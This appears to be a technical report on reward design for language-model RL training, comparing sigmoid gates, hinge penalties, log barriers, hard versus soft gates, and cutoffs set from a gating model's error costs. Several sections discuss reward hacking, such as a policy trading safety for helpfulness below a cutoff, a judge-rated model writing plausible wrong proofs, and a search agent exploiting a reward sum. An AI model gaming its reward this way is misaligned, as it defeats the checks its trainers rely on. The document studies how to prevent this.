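Taking the logarithm of the sigmoid gate's reward turns the product into a sum, log σ + log h. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the policy settles in the same place. Far below the cutoff, the sigmoid is nearly flat, but its logarithm still falls by almost 1 for each further sigmoid width, so even very bad outputs can be ranked.

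*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives this form from probability. The aim is for the trained policy to match the reference policy conditioned on its output being good. By Bayes' rule, that means weighting each of the reference policy's outputs by its probability of being good. The best policy under a KL penalty weights the reference policy's outputs by exp(R/β), so at β = 1 the required reward is the log of that probability.

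They counted a response as good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Reward models trained on comparisons usually follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another is the sigmoid of the difference in their scores. The reward is then

R = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r is the reward model's score for the response and r_ref its score for the reference response, which acts as a cutoff. The reference is necessary because comparisons only determine differences, so a fixed cutoff could be strict on one prompt and lenient on another. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they set r_ref at an estimate of the starting model's 85th percentile on each prompt.

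To combine several properties, they add the log-sigmoids. The sum is the log of the product of the probabilities, so it acts as a soft logical AND. This reading assumes the judgements are independent given the prompt and response. That may not hold if a judge's view of whether an answer is harmful affects whether they call it helpful.

Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each of two properties, and another does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Adding the raw scores gives both responses the same total, while adding the log-sigmoids favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1. The log-sigmoid also reduces the reward for improving a property that is already good. Going from a 0.99 to a 0.999 chance of beating the reference multiplies a response's relative probability by about 10 with raw scores, but by only 1.01 with the log-sigmoid.

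Transforming only one of the scores is less safe. Suppose quality is added as it is, and the gate contributes w · log σ((s − τ)/T). Far below the cutoff, the gate's contribution has a slope of λ = w/T, and this is the steepest it gets. The policy settles at a distance of

T · ln(λ/c − 1)

past the cutoff. That is positive only if λ is more than 2c. If λ is between c and 2c, the policy settles below the cutoff, and if λ is at most c, lowering the gate score always pays.

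When both scores are transformed, as in Wang and colleagues' method, this runaway can't happen if the scores trade off at a constant rate. As the safety score keeps falling, each further unit lost lowers the reward by about 1 point, while the reward from each extra unit of helpfulness shrinks towards zero. If giving up one unit of safety adds one unit of helpfulness, the policy settles where both scores are equally far from their references.

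### A hinge penalty

If T shrinks while the slope λ stays fixed, the log-sigmoid turns into a hinge:

R = h − λ · max(0, τ − s)

The hinge subtracts λ from the reward for each unit the gate score falls below the cutoff τ, and nothing above it. The reward is continuous but has a kink at τ. Raising the gate score lowers the reward by c per unit above the cutoff and changes it by λ − c per unit below. The policy therefore settles exactly at τ if λ is greater than c. If λ is less than c, the policy drifts below the cutoff for as long as lower gate scores keep improving quality.

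A finite slope is enough to put the settling point at the cutoff, but it doesn't make every output pass. As β goes to zero, the outputs gather around τ with a tail on each side, and the tail below has a length proportional to β/(λ − c), compared with β/c for the tail above. The share of outputs that fail is therefore

(1/(λ − c)) / (1/(λ − c) + 1/c) = c/λ

Half the outputs fail at λ = 2c, and 5% fail at λ = 20c. A smaller β makes the failures milder but no less frequent. With a hard gate, lowering β does drive the failure rate to zero, because even a narrow miss loses the whole reward.

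Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), a method from Peng and colleagues, uses a hinge of this kind. It adds a penalty of λ · max(0, C) for each response, where C is the response's cost, so the cutoff is at zero. All prompts share one λ, so a slope that is steep enough for most prompts may be too shallow for one with an unusually strong conflict.

RePO raises λ after each batch in proportion to the batch's average positive cost, up to a maximum. Because only unsafe responses enter that average, λ never falls. Peng and colleagues prove that the penalized problem is equivalent to requiring every response to be safe, but in the proof λ can grow without limit. With the cap, the share of unsafe responses should level off above zero.

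The cap has a practical purpose. *Constrained Deep Networks* (Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues, 2019) included as a baseline an earlier hinge method whose multiplier λ could only increase. The task was to outline the prostate in medical scans while meeting several constraints at once. After 200 epochs, the multiplier for one constraint had reached an average of 350 million, despite a learning rate meant to slow its growth, and the network had failed to learn the task.

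RePO's implementation also departs slightly from a pure hinge. It splits each batch into safe and unsafe responses and trains on helpfulness alone for the safe ones. For the unsafe ones, it uses

(helpfulness term − λ · cost term) / (1 + λ)

The division keeps the two groups on a similar scale as λ grows. Both terms are measured against a critic's predictions, so an unsafe response can become more likely if it was less harmful than the critic predicted.

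Kervadec and colleagues object to hinge-like penalties because a constraint that is already met contributes no gradient. If two constraints compete, an update that fixes the first can break the second, and the next update can undo the fix. This is less of a problem for a policy that samples its outputs, since some samples usually violate the constraint and show where the boundary is. But a hinge doesn't reward the policy for keeping a margin.

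### A curve borrowed from economics

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, combine a hinge with a continuing incentive to improve. They borrow from the utility function that economists use for consumption, in which the first loaf of bread matters far more than the hundredth. They base their transformation on the Inada conditions, which require the slope of this function to be infinite at zero consumption and to fall to zero as consumption grows.

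They apply the transformation to the harmlessness score and add the helpfulness score unchanged. With the settings they chose by grid search, the reward is

R = h + ln(1 + s − τ) if s > τ, and h + 2(s − τ) otherwise

with τ = 0. The slope of the safety term is 2 below the cutoff, drops to 1 just above it, and then falls gradually. This creates three cases:

- If c is less than 1, the policy settles 1/c − 1 past the cutoff, which is 1 at c = 0.5 and 9 at c = 0.1.
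- If c is between 1 and 2, the policy settles exactly at the cutoff.
- If c is more than 2, the policy drifts below it.

Optimizing an ordinary sum of the two scores pushes the gate score up without limit when c is less than 1 and down without limit when c is more than 1. The transformed reward always stops the rise, but it stops the fall only when c is between 1 and 2.

The curve is less severe than the economic model it is based on. That model requires an infinite slope at zero, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues replaced that part of the curve with a straight line only twice as steep as an ordinary sum. A more general version has a parameter for the slope below the cutoff, so a designer could make it steeper. The next section covers whether either kind of transformation produces better models.

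### A log barrier

The logarithm in Maura-Rivero and colleagues' curve would fall to minus infinity one unit below the cutoff if the straight line didn't replace it first. A log barrier moves that point up to the cutoff itself:

R = h + m · log(s − τ)

With the barrier, raising the gate score s adds reward at a rate of m/(s − τ) and lowers quality at a rate of c, so the policy settles at a distance of m/c inside the cutoff τ. With m = 0.05, this margin is 0.5 at c = 0.1 and 0.05 at c = 1. A stronger conflict (larger c) moves the policy closer to the cutoff but never across it, as it can with a sigmoid or a hinge. Compared with sitting at the cutoff, the policy loses c · m/c = m in quality, however strong the conflict is.

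A barrier also changes the shape of the score distribution. With a KL penalty, the barrier multiplies the probability of each passing score by (s − τ)^(m/β), which is zero at the cutoff. If the reference policy's scores are spread evenly just past the cutoff, the trained policy's scores peak at m/c above the cutoff and average (m + β)/c above it.

Barriers come from interior-point methods, a standard family of optimization algorithms that approach a limit from the allowed side. *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* (2018) used a barrier to limit how far each PPO update could move the policy. *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) applied the idea to limits on an agent's behaviour, such as the number of bombs a simulated robot may run into while collecting apples.

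IPO puts the barrier on the average cost, not on each output:

average reward + m · log(limit − average cost)

Applying the barrier to the average cost rather than to each response matters because the logarithm is undefined at or below zero. A language model gives every output some probability, including failing ones, so a plain barrier on each response would make the average reward undefined. The average cost can stay within its limit even when some responses exceed it.

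But averaging also brings back the compensation problem, in which very safe responses make up for unsafe ones. The barrier acts like the multiplier in Safe RLHF, with a value of m divided by the remaining distance to the limit. In the earlier normal example, with c/β = 2 and an average gate score that must stay above 1, a barrier with m/β = 0.5 leaves the average at 1.16, and about 44% of responses would still score below 1.

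Liu and colleagues proved that the barrier reduces reward by at most m for each constraint, if the best policy lies strictly inside the limits. The linear example loses exactly that much. In their simulations, a smaller m led to higher reward and higher cost but slower learning, which is consistent with the policy settling closer to the limit as m falls. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on a more recent method for constrained training, notes that a smaller m also makes the gradients steeper near the boundary.

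Later work used barriers to keep a policy within its limits during training as well as at the end. In *A Safe Exploration Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour designed an algorithm to do this for systems that have to learn while in use.

### Extending the barrier below the cutoff

A policy often starts outside its limits, where the log barrier is undefined. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a randomly initialized network may violate the constraints at the start. Capping the penalty at a large value doesn't help, because the capped part is flat and provides no gradient to guide the policy back within its limits. A zero-out gate has the same problem below its cutoff.

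The usual remedy follows the logarithm until it is a short distance δ from the cutoff and then continues with a simpler function. Kervadec and colleagues continue along a straight line:

m · log δ + m · (s − τ − δ)/δ when s − τ < δ

The line has the same value and slope as the logarithm where the two join, and it is defined for any score. Setting δ = m² gives the line a slope of 1/m. Zhang and colleagues also use a linear extension, which they apply to a critic's prediction of future cost.

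A linear extension can fail in the same way as a hinge. Its slope is m/δ, so the policy settles m/c inside the cutoff only if δ is smaller than m/c. Otherwise the line is too shallow to offset the conflict, and the policy drifts down.

Kim, Lee and Park (2024), in *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards*, use a quadratic extension instead. Engineers had already used this kind of relaxed barrier in robot control, as in *Feedback MPC for Torque-Controlled Legged Robots* (2019). Below the join, the penalty is

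m · [log δ − ½ · (((s − τ − 2δ)/δ)² − 1)]

The slope of this curve is m(2δ − (s − τ))/δ², which keeps growing as the gate score falls. It therefore always becomes steep enough to stop the policy, though possibly on the wrong side. If δ is larger than m/c, the policy settles at 2δ − cδ²/m. With m = 0.1 and c = 1:

| Join distance δ | Linear extension | Quadratic extension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 inside | 0.10 inside |
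| 0.15 | Drifts down | 0.075 inside |
| 0.20 | Drifts down | At the cutoff |
| 0.30 | Drifts down | 0.30 below |

Kim and colleagues set m to 0.1 for every limit on a 45-kilogram four-legged robot, including limits on its joint angles, body height and step timing. They accepted occasional violations because the limits were meant to guide the robot's style of movement. Doubling or halving δ did not noticeably change how well the robot tracked its target speed. That fits the formulas when δ is below m/c, because δ then does not affect the settling point. Much larger or smaller values of δ could distort the movement, for example by making the robot lift its feet too high.

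They also found that a steep penalty at every step can give a robot an incentive to end the episode early and avoid later penalties. To prevent this, they gave the barrier reward its own critic and normalized its advantages separately. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025), which trained a one-legged robot to do flips, likewise predicts the barrier penalty separately from the main reward.

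*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) argues that hinge-like penalties start too late, after a violation, while a log barrier's gradient becomes too large near the limit. Its penalty instead starts at a set fraction of the limit and rises smoothly, with a slope that falls to zero as the constrained quantity approaches the limit. The penalty sets the probability that the episode ends at that step, in which case the robot would lose its future rewards.

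The fading slope avoids the instability, but it also changes where a policy would settle. Suppose each unit of movement towards the limit adds c to the reward, and the trainer subtracts the penalty from that reward. Inside the penalized zone, each further step towards the limit adds less penalty than the one before, so there is no stable point partway through. The policy does best at the start of the zone, keeping the whole margin, if the total penalty across the zone is larger than c times the zone's width. Otherwise it does best at the limit, with no margin left.

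## Do softer gates train better models?

Whether softer gates train better models depends on what the designer softens. In two experiments, rewarding outputs that failed the gate produced worse models than a hard gate. In two others, a graded score beat a yes-or-no verdict, and a score compressed into a fixed range beat an unlimited one. No published experiment appears to vary only how gradually a single gate opens.

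### Three meanings of "soft"

A designer can smooth the cutoff, for example with a sigmoid. A designer can also pay outputs that fail, or drop the yes-or-no verdict and pay a graded score. With a cutoff of 0.5 and a quality score of 0.8, an example of each would pay:

| Rule | s = 0.10 | s = 0.48 | s = 0.52 | s = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Smoothed cutoff (T = 0.02) | 0 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
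| Half pay for failures | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The gate score itself | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

Smoothing the cutoff changes the reward only for outputs close to it. Giving half reward for failing raises the reward of every failing output, including the worst. Rewarding the gate score itself distinguishes among outputs on each side of the cutoff, so a policy that already passes is still rewarded for improving its score. An experiment on one of these changes is therefore weak evidence about the others.

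### Paying wrong answers

In *H2R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) compared a hard gate, a soft gate and no gate on mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 105 problems, each with three parts that build on one another. The last part is usually a proof, so a judge model, o3-mini, compared each response with a human-written solution. It marked the response right or wrong and rated the reasoning from 1 to 5. The training prompts, but not the test prompts, included correct solutions to the first two parts as hints.

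Under the hard gate, a response with a reasoning rating of p earned

R = 0.6 + 0.4 · min(1, p/4) if right, and 0 if wrong

With the soft gate, wrong answers could earn some reward for their reasoning, but Tu and colleagues don't give the formula. The version with no gate used a weighted sum of correctness and reasoning.

| Gate | Accuracy | Problems solved, out of 46 | Hacking measure |
|---|---|---|---|
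| Hard | 45.65% | 21 | 0.0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 19 | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 18 | 34.2% |

The hard gate leads by only two or three problems. Three runs of ordinary GRPO without hints solved between 11 and 16 problems, so chance alone can produce a larger difference.

The hard gate also benefited from tuning. Tu and colleagues tried nine combinations of the base reward (0.6 in the formula) and the rating that earns full marks (4 in the formula). Accuracy ranged from 39.37% to 45.65%, and the table shows the best result. The worst combination did about as badly as no gate at all.

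Another detail of the setup could make a soft gate look worse than it would elsewhere. GRPO compared only two responses at a time, so its normalization gives the better response +1 and the other −1, however small the difference in reward. When both answers are wrong, a hard gate gives the pair no signal. A soft gate that gives slightly more reward for better-sounding reasoning pushes the policy towards the better-sounding wrong answer as strongly as it would push it towards a right answer over a wrong one.

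This matters less in larger groups. If 40% of answers are right, 36% of groups of two contain only wrong answers, compared with 0.03% of groups of 16. In a mixed group of 16, a small reward for a wrong answer is still small compared with the reward for a right one.

### What the hacking measure counts

Tu and colleagues measure hacking as the share of wrong answers with a reasoning rating of 3 or more. They told the judge never to rate a wrong answer above 3, so the measure counts wrong answers that get the highest rating allowed.

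The 0.0% for the hard gate doesn't fit this definition. The gate changes what a wrong answer earns, but the judge still rates its reasoning. Across all test responses, the hard-gate model's average rating was 3.89. Suppose every right answer got a 5 and no wrong answer got more than a 2, as the 0.0% requires. The average would then be

0.4565 · 5 + 0.5435 · 2 = 3.37

which is too low. To reach 3.89, nearly every wrong answer would need a rating of 3, so the measure would be close to 100%.

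The 0.0% may count only wrong answers that earned a reward for their reasoning. By definition, a hard gate never rewards wrong answers, so the figure would be zero whatever the model had learned. Either way, it isn't evidence that the hard gate taught the model to stop writing plausible but invalid proofs.

### Paying for broken rules

The largest difference between a hard and a soft gate comes from a programming task. In *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct to write programs that select items from a list. Each item has a value, and pairs of items can add or remove value when selected together. The selection must also obey rules, such as that some items need a prerequisite and some pairs can't appear together.

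The main part of the reward, with a weight of 0.7, was the value of the selection on a scale from 0 to 1. The hard gate paid this value, h, if the selection broke no rules, and zero otherwise. For a selection that broke v rules, the soft gate paid

h − 0.15 · v

with a minimum of zero. Massoudi and colleagues kept the prompt, the data and the rest of the reward the same, and trained three runs with each gate. On average, 97.83% of selections obeyed every rule with the hard gate, and 57.40% did with the soft gate.

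Under the soft gate, a program can sometimes earn more reward by breaking a rule. Another part of the reward also favoured selections that obeyed the rules. With that part included, the penalty rises to about 0.24 of value for the first broken rule, and is about 0.16 for each further one. A program that breaks one rule to raise its value from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore earns more than one that obeys. Under the hard gate, it would lose the whole 0.9. In the previous section's terms, the soft gate is a hinge too shallow for the conflict.

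The failures fit this explanation. The soft-gate programs most often failed by selecting an item without its prerequisite, which raises the total whenever the prerequisite has a negative value. The selections that obeyed the rules seem to have been about as good as the hard gate's. Massoudi and colleagues report an average shortfall of 43.50% from the best known solution. They count a selection that breaks a rule as a 100% shortfall, and 42.6% of selections broke one, so broken rules account for nearly all of the average.

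However, the training recipe was fragile. Each of the six changes Massoudi and colleagues tried, including the soft gate, lowered the average pass rate to between 57% and 75%. One change kept the hard gate and altered only the scaling of h. Two of its three runs passed 57.50% and 55.20% of the time, much like the soft gate, while the third reached 98.50%. Hard gates can therefore also produce pass rates near 57%.

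The two results may have a common cause. The new scaling divides the value by a number at least as large as before, so h and the jump at the gate either stay the same or shrink. The soft gate also reduces the penalty for a first violation. Both results would make sense if this task needs a large jump, but Massoudi and colleagues didn't vary the size of the jump on its own.

The task also suited a hard gate because programs often passed it. In repeat runs with the hard gate, 86% of groups of 64 programs contained at least one that obeyed every rule, and the average group contained 38 such programs. Programs that broke rules could still earn smaller rewards for correct formatting and for running without errors. On tasks where no attempt passes the gate, partial credit may be the only way to get training started, as with the programming puzzles of Sun and colleagues.

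### Replacing a verdict with a score

A graded score clearly beat a yes-or-no verdict in one experiment on grammar. Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues (2026), in *SAGA*, trained GPT-SW3-1.3B, a small Nordic language model, to continue Danish sentences. Their reward came from a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure. A continuation with no valid sentence scored −1. Any other scored

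0.5 + 0.5 · (0.5c + 0.3d + 0.2m)

where c is the share of its sentences that parsed, d measures how complex their structure was, and m measures how varied the vocabulary was.

The model wrote eight continuations of each prompt, and the trainer paired the best-scoring one with a low-scoring one if the gap between their scores was large enough. Training used direct preference optimization (DPO) rather than a policy gradient. DPO raises the probability of the better continuation in each pair relative to the worse one.

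After four rounds, 99.5% of the model's continuations contained a valid sentence. A version trained on 0/1 verdicts from the parser reached 69.0%, the same as the original model, even though the verdicts rewarded valid sentences. Training on verdicts also made the text more repetitive, lowering the vocabulary measure from 0.90 in the original model to 0.66.

A pass/fail verdict doesn't rank the continuations that pass, so a dull or repetitive one can become the preferred example as easily as a good one. This may explain the loss of variety.

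The two rewards differ in more than how finely they measure grammar, because the 0/1 verdict also leaves out vocabulary. When Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues removed only the vocabulary term, 98.5% of continuations still contained a valid sentence, which suggests that grading the grammar mattered more for the pass rate. But a separate run with the parser reward alone reached only 61.0%. The 99.5% also came from a favourable run, since the average over six seeds was 96.9%. Using that average would still leave a gap of nearly 28 points, but the verdict version was run only once.

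The graded reward also has a hard gate, because it jumps from −1 to at least 0.5 as soon as one sentence parses. Another variant dropped a bonus for a full parse and multiplied c by d instead of adding them, and its pass rate was only 77.0%. Because it made both changes at once, its result doesn't show the effect of the bonus alone. Still, the results support adding a graded score above a jump, and provide no reason to remove the jump.

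The other two experiments had similar results. Tu and colleagues got their best results with a reward that was zero for wrong answers and graded for right ones. Massoudi and colleagues got theirs with a reward that was zero for broken rules and graded for valid selections. In all three experiments, the hard part of the reward separated failures from passes, and the graded part ranked the passes.

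A graded score doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues also trained the model on Icelandic, with a similar graded reward based on a different parser. An online version of DPO, which sampled and scored new text at every step, raised the share of continuations that passed this parser from 70.4% to 82.7%. But the share that passed a second parser, which was not used in training, fell from 75.8% to 71.8%. Their own method, which generated and filtered its preference pairs before training, raised both shares.

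### Limiting a score without a gate

The clearest success for a sigmoid involves no gate at all. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, used a single reward model and passed its score through a sigmoid:

R = σ(r − r_ref)

Here r is the score of the policy's response and r_ref is the score of a response from the starting model. The reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the policy's response. Fu and colleagues call this method Preference as Reward, or PAR. Unlike the log-sigmoid of Wang and colleagues, it leaves out the logarithm, so the reward has a lower bound as well as an upper one.

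They trained Gemma2-2B for one pass through a preference dataset with PPO. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the results on two sets of test prompts, AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates against the starting model, corrected for response length.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped near its running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
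| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Linear rescaling to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the unchanged score made the win rate collapse while the reward kept rising, the usual sign of reward hacking. PAR did best, but rescaling the score linearly came within four points of it on AlpacaEval. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from limiting the reward, and the sigmoid's curve adds much less.

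The limit has to hold as the policy changes. Clipping kept the score within one standard deviation of its running mean. That mean can rise with the policy's rewards, which raises the upper limit too, and this may be why clipping failed.

The model trained with the log-sigmoid lost slightly to the starting model on AlpacaEval but beat it on MT-Bench. Fu and colleagues conclude that the log-sigmoid didn't stop reward hacking in this setting. However, they tested it on only one reward, and Wang and colleagues designed it partly for combining several.

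Fu and colleagues also prove that limited rewards keep training steadier. If the reward at every step is below 1 in size, and each later step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, the variance of the total reward is at most

1/(1 − γ)²

A hard gate that gives a reward of 0 or 0.99 satisfies the same condition as a smooth reward and has the same guarantee, so this isn't a reason to prefer the smooth reward.

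The benefit also depends on the training algorithm. In further tests, PAR beat the unchanged score under PPO and another actor-critic method, but had a smaller effect under GRPO. Fu and colleagues see this as support for their hypothesis that PAR helps in large part by stabilizing the critic, which is harder to train when rewards are very large. GRPO has no critic and already rescales the rewards in each group, so PAR has less to fix.

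### Does the reward need to be differentiable?

Verma replaced a weighted sum of rewards with a smooth correctness gate after his search agent learned to exploit the sum. The gate uses the SiLU function, x · σ(x), which has no cutoff. If x is an answer's F1 score, which measures its word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1, the sigmoid factor σ(x) rises only from 0.5 to 0.73. The function then gives 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer.

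The score-function gradient doesn't need a differentiable reward, as an earlier section showed, so differentiability isn't a reason to use a smooth gate. A smooth gate wouldn't provide a usable derivative here anyway, because F1 is computed from word counts in finished text and doesn't change smoothly with the model's weights.

What a smooth gate does change is how much the sampled rewards differ. Suppose GRPO draws four answers with F1 scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The table compares three rewards, each used alone:

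| Reward | Four rewards | Four advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate at 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No signal |
| SiLU of F1 | 0.05, 0.11, 0.17, 0.24 | −1.31, −0.48, 0.41, 1.38 |
| F1 itself | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

Unlike the hard gate, the SiLU lets the policy learn from these answers, but plain F1 works almost exactly as well. The advantage comes from giving partly correct answers different rewards, and the smooth curve adds almost nothing. A reward with several small steps, at 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35, would also rank all four answers, although it has no useful derivative anywhere.

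The same correction applies to one of Fu and colleagues' explanations. They argue that PAR learns quickly at first because the sigmoid is steepest at zero, where the policy starts. The steep slope helps because it gives similar responses noticeably different rewards, not because PPO uses the sigmoid's gradient. Under GRPO, this benefit mostly disappears because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant slope.

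### Has anyone changed only the width?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a gate's width. Tu et al. and Massoudi et al. changed the reward for failing outputs, Fakharzadehjahromy et al. changed what the reward measures, and Verma added a gate where there had been none.

Fu and colleagues came closest to testing this. They compared the ordinary sigmoid with versions two and three times as steep, equivalent to gate widths of 1, ½ and ⅓. But the sigmoid was the whole reward rather than a gate on a separate quality score, and they didn't include a hard step. Their conclusions are about where to centre the curve, not how steep to make it. Curves centred on the reference response's score gave higher win rates than curves that ignored it.

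They also moved the steepest sigmoid 3 points to the right:

R = σ(3 · (r − r_ref − 3))

A policy that matches the reference then starts nine widths below the midpoint, where the reward is about 0.0001 and barely changes from one response to the next. Early win rates were lower, and the policy later began to hack the reward. This is evidence against placing a narrow gate far above the starting policy, but it doesn't show whether a wider gate with the same midpoint would have trained a better model.

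A direct test would keep the gate score, the quality score and the cutoff fixed, and train several runs at each of several gate widths, including zero. The width would still affect both how easily the policy learns and where the best policy settles, which can be below the cutoff if the gate is wide. A wide gate could therefore produce more failures even if it made learning easier. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could repeat the comparison, adjusting the cutoff at each width so that the best policy always settles at the same gate score.

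## How strict should the cutoff be, given the gating model's errors?

The cutoff that minimizes average harm is the score at which letting an output through does as much harm, on average, as stopping it. If passing a bad output is worse than blocking a good one, this cutoff is stricter than the gating model's own decision boundary. In training, enough outputs must also pass for the policy to learn. Few experiments vary only the cutoff, and most of those involve filters on training data, not reward gates.

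### From the costs of errors to a cutoff

A gating model's decision boundary is the score at which an output is equally likely to be good or bad. A designer can set the cutoff above or below that score without retraining the model.

Let p(s) be the probability that an output with gate score s is harmful, A the cost of a false pass and B the cost of a false block. Letting the output through costs p(s) · A on average, and stopping it costs (1 − p(s)) · B. Stopping it is cheaper when

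p(s) > B/(A + B)

If harm becomes less likely as the score rises, the best cutoff is the score at which passing and blocking have the same expected loss. If a false pass and a false block are equally bad, that is the decision boundary, where the chance of harm is 50%. If a false pass is nine times as bad as a false block, the gate should stop anything with more than a 10% chance of harm.

Suppose 10% of a policy's outputs are harmful. Gate scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 for harmful outputs and on 1 for good ones. The odds that an output with score s is harmful are then e^(−2s)/9, which puts the best cutoff at ½ · ln(A/(9B)). For 1,000 outputs:

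| Cost of a false pass, in false blocks | Best cutoff | False passes | False blocks | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.10 | 54 | 16 | 94% |
| 9 | 0 | 16 | 143 | 77% |
| 100 | 1.20 | 1 | 523 | 38% |

The best cutoff also depends on how often the policy produces harmful outputs. If training cuts their share from 10% to 1% and the score distributions of harmful and harmless outputs stay the same, the best cutoff falls from 0 to −1.20 when passing a harmful output counts as nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one. It falls because harmful outputs are rarer, so a low score is more often the gating model's mistake. A safer policy would therefore need a more lenient gate, unless optimization has raised the scores of the remaining harmful outputs.

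### Llama 2's cutoff of 0.15

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 for its cutoff on Meta's safety test set. Precision is the share of responses below the cutoff that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe responses that fall below it. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 responses are unsafe, the gate stops about 55 of them, lets about 45 through, and also stops about 7 safe ones.

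Compared with no gate, a gate with a cutoff of 0.15 prevents 55 false passes and adds 7 false blocks. It is worth having unless a false block is more than about eight times as bad as a false pass. This doesn't show that 0.15 is the best cutoff, because precision averages over every response below the cutoff, while the best cutoff depends on the responses close to it, which are probably less likely to be unsafe than the average.

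If the score were an accurate probability of being safe, a cutoff of 0.15 would stop only responses with more than an 85% chance of being unsafe. That would be the best cutoff if a false block were 5.7 times as bad as a false pass, which is an odd judgment for a safety gate. The low cutoff makes more sense given that responses to tagged prompts always earned the safety score, so an unsafe one that scored 0.3 still wasn't rewarded for helpfulness. The cutoff mattered only on untagged prompts, where unsafe responses were presumably rare and a strict gate would have stopped mostly good ones.

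The estimate of 7 false blocks also assumes that the test set had the same share of unsafe responses as the 1,000 in the example. If half the test set was unsafe, the same precision and recall would mean that the gate blocked 6.8% of safe responses. At that rate, it would make 61 false blocks in the 1,000, and its precision would fall to 47%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the measured precision of models that check code also depends partly on how often the policy is right. Meta's figures describe a test set, so we can't use them to work out how many errors the gate made on the policy being trained.

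### When a stricter cutoff doesn't help

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models* (2026) roughly measures p(s) for a real guard model, Llama-Guard-3-8B. The model scored 20 responses to each prompt on a scale from −1 to 1, and GPT-4 judged which were safe. The share of safe responses rose sharply as scores approached 0, then levelled off at about 90%.

On that plateau, p(s) is about 10% whatever the score. If a false pass is less than nine times as bad as a false block, every response scoring above 0 should pass. If it is worse than that, the designer should block them all, because the gating model's scores don't separate the harmful responses from the harmless ones. A stricter cutoff would only block more of both. Some of the remaining 10% may be GPT-4's mistakes, but the designer would need a better gating model to find out which.

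A better model can reduce both kinds of error at once. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes a model that judges whether agents have completed tasks on a computer. At a cutoff that gave it the same rate of false passes as a rival judge, it recognized 70% of successes on one benchmark, while the rival recognized 54%. In a similar comparison with a second rival, it recognized 80% and the rival 72%.

Designers can also train the gating model to be stricter. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) compares two judges of programming solutions, one of which lost an extra 0.5 of reward whenever it accepted a wrong program. On hard problems, the penalty raised the precision of its acceptances from 77.78% to 80.98% but lowered the share of correct programs it accepted from 76.67% to 62.86%. For every 100 correct programs, the stricter judge made about 7 fewer false passes and 14 more false blocks. It is therefore better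 on those problems only if a false pass does at least about twice as much harm as a false block.

The right cutoff can also depend on whose definition of harm the designer adopts. The guard model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* labels text safe, controversial or unsafe, and users can count controversial text as either safe or unsafe. On Aegis, a set of labelled prompts, the largest version had an F1 score of 91.4 when controversial prompts counted as unsafe and 76.0 when they counted as safe. On OpenAI's moderation set, which has more permissive labels, counting them as safe gave the higher score, 81.3 compared with 68.8.

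### What the errors do to learning

The cost rule treats each output separately, but a policy learns from the difference in average reward between good and bad outputs. Suppose a gate pays 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and stops a share r of bad outputs and a share f of good ones. Good outputs earn 1 − f on average and bad ones earn 1 − r, so the difference is

J = r − f

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, explains that subtracting the group's mean reward leaves a learning signal proportional to J. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that, in a simplified version of GRPO, the share of bad outputs shrinks towards zero if J is positive, grows if J is negative, and only drifts if J is zero. By this account, training with an inaccurate gate can still produce the right behaviour if J is positive, but more slowly.

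Both analyses assume that the gating model's errors depend only on whether an output is good or bad. With a fixed cutoff, the same kinds of bad output can pass every time, so the policy may still learn to produce them even when J is positive.

J is largest at the score where p(s) equals the overall share of harmful outputs. In the normal example, J is 0.68 at that cutoff, which is 0, and falls to 0.44 at −1.10 and 0.41 at 1.20. If a false pass is 100 times as bad as a false block, the cutoff that minimizes the expected harm from errors gives a much weaker signal than a more lenient one.

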